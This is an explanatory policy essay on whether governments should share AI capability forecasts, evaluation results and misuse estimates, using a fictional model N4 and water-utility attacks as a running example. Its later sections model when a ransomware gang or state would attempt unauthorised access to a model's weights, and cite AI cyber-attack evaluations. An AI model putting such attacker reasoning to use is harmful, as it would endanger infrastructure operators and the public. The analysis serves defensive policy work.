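# Sharing AI Risk Estimates and Capability Forecasts Between Governments

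## What governments forecast about AI and how they share it

Several governments employ people to work out what the most capable AI models can do, what the next ones will be able to do, and how someone might misuse them. Some governments know much more than others. The United Kingdom and the United States run AI institutes that test advanced models, and developers let these institutes examine some models before release. Most other governments depend on what the developers and the institutes publish. Officials and researchers disagree about how much the better-informed governments should share, and with whom. A warning some months ahead could give a hospital system or a water regulator time to prepare. If the same warning leaked and described a particular model in enough detail, a criminal group or a hostile state could learn from it which model was worth breaking into.

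### Forecasts, estimates and test results

Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of knowledge a government would share, and people often use "forecast", "risk assessment" and "evaluation" loosely for all of it. To keep these terms apart, suppose that a fictional developer called Norrland is training a model, N4, and that officials worry about attacks on the computers that control water utilities.

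A *capability forecast* predicts what future models will be able to do by a given date, ideally with a probability. For example, Norrland's researchers might estimate in January that there is a 60% chance that by October N4 will be able to break into a typical utility's control network without human help.

An *evaluation result* is a measurement of what an existing model can do. In October an AI institute has the finished N4 attack 40 simulated networks, and the model breaks into 22.

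A *risk estimate* is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm from AI is. A ministry might estimate a 2% chance that AI will cut off water to more than 100,000 people for over a day in the coming year, either through an attack or because an AI system installed by a water utility fails.

A *misuse estimate* is a risk estimate for deliberate harm. It may include the kind of attack, the model used and the help the model gives. For example, the ministry's analysts might judge that a moderately skilled ransomware gang would succeed against one in ten utilities with N4 and one in fifty without it. They might also judge that N4 helps most with getting from the office network to the pumps.

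An analyst cannot get from the 22 networks out of 40 to the 2% without what evaluators call a risk model. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* defines this as a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm in the world. For N4, the theory would have to cover how many gangs want to attack utilities, how well the utilities defend themselves and whether Norrland's safeguards hold. Evaluators have not agreed that every evaluation needs a risk model.

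The four also differ in when they are useful. Norrland's forecast helps a regulator only if it arrives well before October. The institute's result is firmer, but it comes after N4 has been built, when the model may soon be on sale. The misuse estimate is probably the most useful document for whoever defends the water supply. The same information would interest the gang, which would learn that N4 is useful enough to justify stealing an account or a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone with a copy can run it).

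### Who knows first

AI developers are the first to have information about the models they plan to train. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) notes that before a company begins training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, it already knows when training should start and end, how much computation it will use and what data it will train on. The company should also have a prediction of the model's capability level and of whether the model will approach one of the company's own risk thresholds. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it, suggest roughly how capable the model should be, so an official who receives all of this information can check the prediction against the training plans. If a company declares an enormous training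 run but predicts modest abilities, the official would have reason to ask for an explanation.

Until about 2024, Belfield wrote, governments had no advance warning of a powerful new model and learned of it from the company's blog post. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and to share what was too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". Under this promise, an American company would share its predictions with the US government, but the promise leaves open whether the US government passes them on to anyone else. The promise is also voluntary. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the US executive order that had required developers to report on their largest training runs.

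Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 and had examined more than 30 by the end of 2025. Until then, it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By October 2026, its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* noted. The American agency has a role in the Trump administration's arrangements for testing frontier models before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

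Governments that have no institute, or whose institute gets no early access from developers, see a new model only when the public does.

### What Britain publishes

The clearest example of an official forecast is *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the cyber defence branch of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The forecast covered the next two years. Its main judgement, according to the NCSC's announcement, was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over that period.

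The successor, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, appeared in May 2025. It attaches a standard probability term to each judgement. The terms come from a yardstick that British intelligence analysts share, and each term stands for a numerical range.

| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Term the NCSC chose | Range on the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient | almost certain | 95–100% |
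| AI-enabled tools give more states and non-state groups the means to intrude | highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same | realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | unlikely | 25–35% |
| AI for cyber defence becomes available to everyone | remote chance | 0–5% |

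The judgement about fully automated attacks is a capability forecast, with a date and a probability. The one about critical systems is closer to a risk estimate, and it is conditional. The analysts also thought the technology was likely to surprise them. The NCSC does not name any models or quantify how much AI helps attackers. Since its analysts drew on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources, the published text is presumably the part of a larger judgement that the agency was willing to make public.

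The AI Security Institute (AISI) based its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, on two years of its own tests. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the cyber tasks that a human apprentice could do. By late 2025, they completed about half. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete a cyber task normally requiring more than ten years of experience. AISI also found that the length of cyber tasks models could finish on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months, which it gave as an upper bound on the doubling time.

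The AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that the document should not be read as a forecast. The caution is fair, because the trend may not hold. In mid-2025 models could complete, with a 50% chance of success, cyber tasks that take an expert a little over an hour. If that length doubles every eight months, it reaches about eight hours, a full working day, by mid-2027. By May 2026 AISI was reporting that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends, so this extrapolation would have been too slow.

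AISI pooled its results so that readers could not rank developers, and it withheld details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. One figure it published comes close to a misuse estimate. People without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI did not name the models used. It has named models elsewhere. In spring 2026 it published a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it described as the second model to solve one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

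The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the report as a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers, and as a guide to policy.

### The European duty to forecast

The European Union instead asks developers for dates. Its AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice. Companies may adopt it voluntarily as a way of complying, according to Georgetown University's CSET. The chairs who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations.

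The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each company that signs it to write a safety framework. For each risk, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond the company's current model. Under Measure 1.1, it must also contain "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee" having a model that goes beyond "the highest systemic risk tier already reached by any of their existing models". The estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and they may draw on surveys and joint forecasts by several companies. The company must justify its estimates and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

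Norrland, for instance, might define one tier as helping a user exploit known software flaws and the next as breaking into a defended network unaided. If its best existing model had reached only the lower tier, Norrland would have to say when it expected one of its models to reach the higher one, perhaps "between August and December". Under Measure 3.4, it would also have to give a separate judgement of the probability and severity of harm, for which a word such as "moderate" can be enough.

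The wording seems to let companies give a very wide range of dates. Each company also defines its own tiers, so two companies that both expect to reach their next tier in 2027 may be predicting quite different abilities, and anyone combining their forecasts has to translate between them. Still, of the instruments described here, this duty comes closest to giving a public authority an ongoing supply of companies' capability forecasts. A company must give the Commission's AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and must reassess the framework at least every twelve months after putting a model on the market.

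It is less clear whether the AI Office can use what it receives. In a statement that accompanied the code, the chairs and vice-chairs complained that nobody in the Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI development and working out its implications for the Office's work. They asked for a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical records. They also wanted the Office to use its unusual access in talks with other jurisdictions, while protecting trade secrets and security. The Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever companies submit, so the Office does not automatically pass a company's forecast to governments outside the EU, or even in full to member states.

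### Channels between governments

The obvious place for institutes to share findings is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or the Network. It began with a statement of intent that governments signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) treats as its founding document. Italy and Germany had signed the statement and looked like potential members, but that September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

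The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their *Mission statement* sets out plans to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and to share the most relevant results "as appropriate", which leaves each member to decide what is appropriate. This commitment covers research results but does not mention forecasts. At the same meeting, the members presented a joint statement on how to assess risk and findings from a first joint testing exercise, according to the fact sheet that NIST published for the Network's launch.

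Since then the Network has shifted further towards testing methods. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name, a change that Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, attribute to a "re-focus" of its priorities. Britain became coordinator, and in the announcement from DSIT (2025), the British technology ministry, AISI's interim director said the focus would be on helping partners develop rigorous and practical tests. The American account has a more national tone. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part to further technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

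In February 2026 the members published a list of points on which they agreed, such as stating an evaluation's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty. They listed what evaluators should share and withhold as an open question. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper on that question by Canada's institute. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as test sets on chemical, biological or cyber attacks and findings about how to defeat safeguards. The paper covered sharing evaluation results but not forecasts.

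The first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Best Practice*, is narrower still. Members completed it around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, studies that measure how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. Two institutes that follow it should get comparable scores for N4, which is useful, but it would not help them decide what those scores mean for a water utility. The members next plan to cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

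Two scientific bodies reach many more countries. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and reviews published research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. According to the report's *Second Key Update* (2025), representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD advise Bengio, but they give only technical feedback and endorse no policy. The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary assessing existing research on non-military AI. Both bodies can relay published forecasts and give officials in many countries the same starting point, but neither is tasked with sharing information that only one government has.

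Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to cooperate on testing. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* records that their institutes jointly tested the biological, cyber and software abilities of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November. The partnership has outlasted a change of American administration and two changes to the American institute's name. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still listed the American institute among its technical partners. The joint test assessed an existing model, not future capabilities. The two institutes may well share forecasts too, but nothing public shows that they do.

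Governments are more likely to share forecasts based on secret sources through their intelligence services. The NCSC says it works closely with international partners to get expert input for its assessments, and some of those partners presumably see more than the public version. Rival governments have less practice sharing forecasts this way, though the United States and China have begun to talk about AI. A government outside these partnerships must rely on the NCSC's public forecast of how AI will affect cyber defences, which doesn't name any models.

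## The case for sharing: early warning and a common view of risk

Advocates of wide sharing argue mostly that it serves the sharing government's own interests. Cyber attacks and diseases cross borders, so a government that keeps a warning to itself may still suffer when its neighbours fail to prepare. Thurnherr (2025) argued similarly in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that if the British and American institutes gave the rest of the Network their risk estimates and capability forecasts, other countries could anticipate developments earlier and members could come closer to agreeing on the risk.

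### Time to prepare

According to Belfield, a government with advance notice of a powerful model could prepare its cyber defenders and police, help schools and universities adjust, and set up retraining for workers. Belfield also expected notice to prevent overreaction, since officials caught unprepared may impose the wrong restrictions. Belfield was writing about companies that warn governments, but the reasoning also applies to governments that warn each other.

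Suppose a water utility abroad needs seven months to replace the equipment its engineers use to log in remotely. If its government hears Norrland's forecast in January, the utility can finish in August, two months before N4 is due. If the government first hears of N4 when it goes on sale in October, the utility won't finish until the following May, and attackers will have seven months to use the model against the old equipment. The forecast gave only a 60% chance, but a false alarm would not waste all the money, because the new equipment also keeps out other attackers.

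Senior officials of six cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a shared forecast of this kind in June 2026. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they predicted that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months. They asked organisations to disconnect systems that need not be online, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse their response to a breach. The officials conceded that none of this advice was new, so the forecast mainly changed how soon organisations should act. It gave no probability and named no specific capability, which makes it hard for a water company, for example, to decide what to fix first.

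The American government has also tried to keep a head start for itself. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. By October it had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The official's reason was the early-warning argument applied to the United States alone. A forecast could have given allies some of the same time to prepare without giving them the models.

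Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues argued in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) that the United States and its allies should assess threats and build defences together. They reasoned that the people who study a threat are usually best at working out how to counter it, much as vaccine designers need to work with the pathogen. On this view, an ally that receives advice without the assessment behind it will design worse defences. But they had a coalition of capable allies in mind, so their case for sharing the most sensitive assessments does not extend to every government.

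A government can also start preparing without a forecast. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) examines Britain's national risk register, the list of emergencies the government plans for. The register requires a likelihood for each entry, looks only a short way ahead and treats AI as a chronic pressure, so it leaves out sudden AI emergencies. A credible shared estimate might get one added. The paper proposes that planners work out what they would need across many scenarios rather than rely on a single forecast. This seems right for basic preparations, such as the power to make a company hand over information. A forecast is more useful for deciding what to buy first and how quickly.

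### One likelihood, different limits

Thurnherr separated two questions that governments tend to argue about together. The first is how much risk to accept, a political decision that each jurisdiction may want to make for itself. The second is how likely a harm is and what its consequences would be, a matter of evidence on which governments can work towards agreement.

Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to install manual controls at their water utilities before N4 arrives. The controls cost 100 million and would avert a loss of 500 million if an attack came. A government that puts the probability of an attack at *p* expects the controls to save 500*p* million, so paying for them makes sense when *p* is above 20%.

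The first government puts the risk at 5%, so it expects the controls to save 25 million and doesn't install them. The second puts the risk at 40%, expects the controls to save 200 million, and installs them. The two governments then pool their evidence and settle on 22.5%, halfway between their estimates. Both now expect the controls to save 112.5 million, so both install them.

Pooling can also make governments less cautious. If the second government had started at 25%, it would have installed the controls on its own. The average of 5% and 25% is 15%, which is below the limit, so neither government acts after pooling. If 15% is correct, pooling saves the second government an expected 25 million. If 25% is correct, each government passes up an expected gain of 25 million.

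Governments that agree on the probability can also still choose different policies. A third government with older utilities might have to pay 150 million for the same protection, which would then be worth buying only if the probability were above 30%. It could accept the 22.5% estimate and still decline, and the others would know that cost was the reason.

Averaging two estimates is a crude way to pool evidence, though. If both governments start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and each runs a different test of N4 that cuts the odds of an attack to a third of what they were, each now estimates a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) and pays for the controls. If they exchange only their estimates, they see that they agree and keep paying. If they exchange the test results, and the tests are independent, the combined odds are 1 to 9, or 10%, and neither has reason to pay. The reverse can also happen. Two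 governments that start at 10% and each see the odds triple would reach 25% separately but 50% together. Sharing only an estimate is safer because an attacker who obtained it would learn less than from the evidence behind it, but the partner government also learns less.

### Developers and the laxest jurisdiction

Developers could also benefit from a common view of risk. Thurnherr expected institutes that shared one to make more similar requests, which would let companies work on safety measures instead of reconciling conflicting demands. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already warned that developers might be unwilling to export to countries with inconsistent or unsuitable rules. According to *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026), the same system can be classed as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another, so its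 developer has to repeat assessments.

The common technical standards proposed there would probably address the problem more directly than a shared forecast, which removes only the conflicts that come from different beliefs about what a model can do. The EU has a binding AI Act while the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and agreement about N4 would not change that.

A developer that dislikes one country's rules may also move to another. This is a form of *regulatory arbitrage*, in which a company arranges its business so that weaker rules apply. Lancieri's *AI regulation* examines how countries and companies use AI rules strategically. Its simplest model has three steps. A government first decides whether to regulate conduct it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then either adapt their products or try to escape the rules. Finally, the government either tolerates some escape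 or extends its rules across borders. The United Nations University warned that uncoordinated rules could lead to a "regulatory race to the bottom", in which standards fall as companies and governments pursue short-term gains.

When governments estimate the same risk differently, developers can more easily avoid strict rules by choosing where to train. If the government that puts the risk at 5% requires nothing of Norrland, while the one that puts it at 40% requires months of testing, Norrland has a reason to train N4 in the first country. Once both put the risk at 22.5%, the first government will find it harder to justify having no rules.

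This works only if the first government was lax because it thought the risk was small. A government may accept that N4 is dangerous and still want the jobs and tax revenue, especially if most of the damage would fall on other countries. The governments would then need an agreement on the rules themselves. If pooling leaves every government below its limit, there is also less reason to move, but only because they are all lax.

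### Governments that cannot test models

Countries with no institute of their own would probably gain the most from sharing. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It cited a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It also described the global South as more vulnerable to misuse, because countries there have less capacity to limit the damage.

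Governments have few arrangements for sharing forecasts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) puts readiness for cross-border risk notification, case sharing and joint exercises below 30%. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among the items on its agenda, but this item covers incidents, vulnerabilities and emerging threats more than forecasts.

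In late November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that he was opening the AI Security Institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", under which developers would be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of. The United States may be harder to persuade. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and the American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

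The institutes that share would benefit too. Thurnherr pointed out that the British and American institutes have limited capacity, and that partners with early access to their research could add to it instead of repeating it. Partners also know about local conditions that a tester in London may not. The UN panel noted that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data, and that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money services in local languages. A misuse estimate made without that knowledge could be too low for Kenya.

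Thurnherr also thought that openness would build trust. Britain and the United States have developers within their borders, so others may hold them more responsible for preventing harm. Sharing what they know would be a "confidence building measure" that signals they take this responsibility seriously, and it could make closer cooperation possible later. A government that has received several accurate warnings has some reason to believe the next one, even if the sender cannot reveal its sources. A warning that turned out to be wrong, or that seemed timed to help the sender's own companies, would reduce that trust.

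### International scientific assessments

Governments can also build a common view through a public scientific process. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), written after an expert workshop in July 2024, argues that a shared scientific picture of AI's risks is an important first step towards collective action. It cites climate change, biodiversity and radiation, where shared science was necessary for progress but did not guarantee it.

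Pouget and colleagues doubted that one body could provide a shared picture of AI risk. Governments accept findings more readily when their own officials took part, but their involvement slows the work and invites bargaining. Representatives of 195 states approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, and the whole process typically takes five to seven years. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Pouget and colleagues thought this danger was greatest when a report assigns likelihoods to future events. They therefore recommended a broad UN report, which states would help to write, and a separate annual report on advanced AI, which independent scientists would write and which could include forecasts.

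The UN has since chosen a different design, which resembles the second proposal more than the first because its panel of independent scientists had full discretion over the preliminary report. The panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The annual report on advanced AI has also continued. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) added scenarios and forecasts to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, to help with what they call the "evidence dilemma": officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. Forecasts are useful here because officials can have them before harm occurs.

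Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries, possibly the AI institutes, could collect companies' private data for such assessments and filter, aggregate and anonymise it before publication.

International cooperation also takes substantial resources, and not every AI issue justifies it. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare et al., 2024) compared nine policy areas on four factors: harms that cross borders, the risk of regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity to govern, and the need for national systems to work together. It found strong benefits from cooperating on model evaluations, risk management protocols, incident monitoring, oversight of computing providers, and methods for tracing the origin of content. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation.

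Sharing forecasts was not one of the nine areas. It would probably do well on the same four factors for cyber and biological misuse, where the harm crosses borders and few governments can make their own forecasts. The case for sharing is weaker for more domestic risks, such as how AI tools might fail in one country's benefits system.

### When every government makes the same mistake

If many governments rely on one forecast and it is wrong, they will all be wrong. Suppose the shared estimate of an attack with N4 is 15% and the true probability is 30%. Every government with a limit of 20% then leaves its water utilities unprotected. If the governments had made their own estimates, some would probably have put the probability above 20% and installed the controls. Thurnherr called this danger a research "monoculture" and added that an institute may find it harder to correct a strategy after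 sharing it with several others.

The more the forecasters' errors overlap, the less averaging their forecasts improves accuracy. Suppose nine governments forecast when a capability will arrive, and each forecast has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the average has a typical error of 12/√9, or 4 months. If eight governments copy the ninth, the typical error is still 12 months, although it looks as if nine governments agree. Real forecasts fall somewhere in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two governments' errors, the typical error of the average is 12 × √(0.5 + 0.5/9), or about 9 months.

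Governments can reduce this risk and still share. Each can record its own estimate before it sees anyone else's, exchange estimates and reasons, and keep the original figure after revising it. They also need different sources of information. The UN panel noted that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Nine institutes might therefore repeat one company's mistake. Zelikow and colleagues call for governments to develop their own capacity to evaluate the most dangerous risks, and partly for this reason, that capacity matters even among allies that share everything. The two international assessments also overlap, since Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

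A small country loses little by relying on other governments' forecasts instead of employing its own forecasters, provided that at least a few governments keep forecasting. With the same correlation of 0.5, the average of three forecasts has a typical error of just under 10 months, and adding six more reduces it only to about 9 months.

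## The case for withholding: how a misuse estimate can guide an attacker

A government that receives a forecast may leak it through a spy, a careless official or a hacked mailbox. If each of ten governments has a 2% chance of leaking a document, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Most forecasts would do little harm if leaked, and the NCSC publishes its own. The case for withholding applies to misuse estimates detailed enough to act on. Thurnherr warned that such an estimate may give a malicious actor an incentive to seek unauthorised access, that is, to use a model or hold its weights without the developer's permission.

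### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *information hazard* for a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to succeed in copying it. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea or fact, even one that is already public.

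A misuse estimate for N4 would contain no attack code or weights, so it is hardly a data hazard. It may be an idea hazard, if no criminal has yet thought of using a model to get from a utility's office network to its pumps. It is mostly an attention hazard, because criminals already know that water utilities run on computers and that AI models can write attacks, and they would learn from the estimate that combining the two is worth their time.

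Drawing attention to a method of attack can help an adversary, who otherwise faces what Bostrom called a "vast search task" in finding which of countless ways to do harm is most likely to work. Suppose a gang has 20 possible projects, only one of which would work, and tries them in random order. It will need 10.5 tries on average. If a leaked estimate narrows the list to four, including the one that works, it will need 2.5. Bostrom concluded that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A leak of an accurate misuse estimate is therefore more dangerous than a leak of a poor one.

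Biosecurity researchers have worked on this problem for longer than AI researchers. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) mentions in passing that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. The paper proposes several ways to judge how hazardous a piece of information is. Many harmful projects need several pieces of knowledge, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to release. Information is also more hazardous when it can replace a resource that attackers lack. A gang that cannot hire an expert in industrial control systems would gain a good deal from learning that N4 can do that expert's work. When nobody is sure how hazardous something is, the paper usually favours caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it.

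### When an attempt pays

A simple calculation shows how an estimate could turn into an incentive. An attempt to get into a model pays if

chance of access × believed chance that the model helps × value of the help > cost of the attempt.

Suppose a ransomware gang plans to attack 50 water utilities. If the ministry's estimate is right, five of the attacks would succeed with N4 and one without it. If each success is worth 25 to the gang, the four extra successes are worth 100. The gang has a 5% chance of getting into N4, and trying costs 2, including the risk of arrest.

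At first the gang knows little about N4 and sees a 10% chance that it would help. An attempt is then worth 0.05 × 0.10 × 100, or 0.5, which is less than its cost of 2. After reading a leaked estimate, the gang raises its belief to 60%. The same attempt is now worth 3, so the gang goes ahead. It would break even at a belief of 40%.

The gang also has to believe what it reads. If it suspects that officials exaggerate, or that they planted the document to catch thieves, its belief might rise only to 30% and it would stay away. An estimate can also deter attackers. A gang that already believed there was a 50% chance would be planning an attempt, but would give up if it read a credible finding that N4 hardly helps.

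### Who would change their plans

The same leak affects different attackers very differently. In these examples, all three end up with a belief of 60%.

| Attacker | Chance of access | Value | Cost | Belief before | Expected gain before | Expected gain after | Effect of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 0.5% | 100 | 2 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.3 | none, never tries |
| Ransomware gang | 5% | 100 | 2 | 10% | 0.5 | 3 | starts trying |
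| Well-informed state | 20% | 1,000 | 40 | 55% | 110 | 120 | none, tries anyway |

The state's intelligence service follows AI closely and has probably run its own tests on similar models, so it learns little from the estimate. The amateur learns a lot but cannot use the information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the actors in between as being in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

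How much this matters depends on how many attackers are in that zone. Lewis and colleagues reasoned that when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, defenders can share easily discovered hazards widely, because those attackers probably know them already. When there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicising even an easy insight can be risky, because many of them would never have reached it alone. Cybercrime is closer to the second case, which weakens the common argument for openness that hostile states already know about the hazards.

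The table leaves out people who can make an attempt with almost no effort. Someone who already has a contractor's login may try a model out of curiosity, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

### Which details matter

The model's name probably matters most. If the estimate said that one of five new models would help, without naming it, a gang that trusted the 60% figure would put the chance for each model at 12%. An attempt with any one of them would be worth 0.6, well below the cost.

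The kind of harm also changes the calculation. A gang that wants ransom money has no use for a model that helps design pathogens, so it can't tell from an estimate that names only "serious misuse" whether the help would be of any value to it. The size of the help matters too. If N4 raised the gang's success rate only from one in fifty to one in twenty-five, the gang would gain one extra success in fifty attempts instead of four. The value would fall to 25 and the attempt would be worth 0.75.

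An estimate that includes the model, the attack and how much the model helps is more useful to an attacker than one that includes only two of these.

Withholding an estimate can itself alert attackers to the danger. Bostrom noted that an adversary who sees someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. Suppose attackers know that one of ten new models would help them. If an institute publishes reassuring estimates for the other nine, they can infer that the tenth is the dangerous one. If it publishes estimates for only five of the harmless models, each of the remaining five has a 20% chance of being the dangerous one, which is too low for them to act on. Lewis and colleagues argue that late attempts at secrecy are especially likely to fail, because attackers can learn from a public dispute over whether to release something which approach the experts fear. A government that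 means to withhold some estimates would do better to decide which kinds before it knows the results.

### Security as a substitute for secrecy

Better security at the developer reduces the harm a leak can do. If Norrland halves the gang's chance of access to 2.5%, an attempt is worth only 1.5 even after the leak, which is less than it costs, so the gang gives up. Below 2%, the gang would not try even if it were certain that N4 helps. The state is harder to deter, because halving its chance to 10% still leaves an expected gain of 60 against a cost of 40. Its chance would have to fall below about 7% before the attempt stopped being worthwhile.

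Securing N4 also protects it against attackers who never saw the estimate, which keeping the estimate secret does not. If a government must choose between guarding a document about N4 and helping Norrland guard N4, helping Norrland is probably the better use of its effort.

The long notice that makes a capability forecast useful to a water regulator also helps an attacker. Nobody can steal N4's weights in January, because the model does not exist yet. But an attacker who reads in January that N4 will matter in October has nine months to recruit an employee or study Norrland's suppliers, which could raise the chance of access well above 5%.

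### When open-weight models catch up

An attacker has little reason to steal N4 once an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone may download, is just as useful to them.

In cybersecurity, open-weight models may trail the best closed models by only months. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched the open-weight model GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranked it first among open-weight models on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported its score as 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some scores on the index are based on only a few tests.

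Other estimates are shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Part of the difference is probably because Lee and Barry looked back from October, whereas AISI measured the time between model releases. GLM-5.3 trailed GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by only four or five months when counted from its August launch. AISI's method suits the attacker's problem better because it measures how long the attacker would have to wait.

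Suppose an open-weight model as capable as N4 will appear six months after N4. Stolen access is worth 100 to the gang if it can use N4 for all six months, and proportionately less if it starts later. With a belief of 60% and a 5% chance of access, the gang needs a value of at least 67 to cover its costs, so the attempt is no longer worthwhile after two months. If the lag were four months, with the same value per month, the gang would only break even if it started on the first day. A leaked estimate that is dangerous at first might therefore tempt no attackers a few months later.

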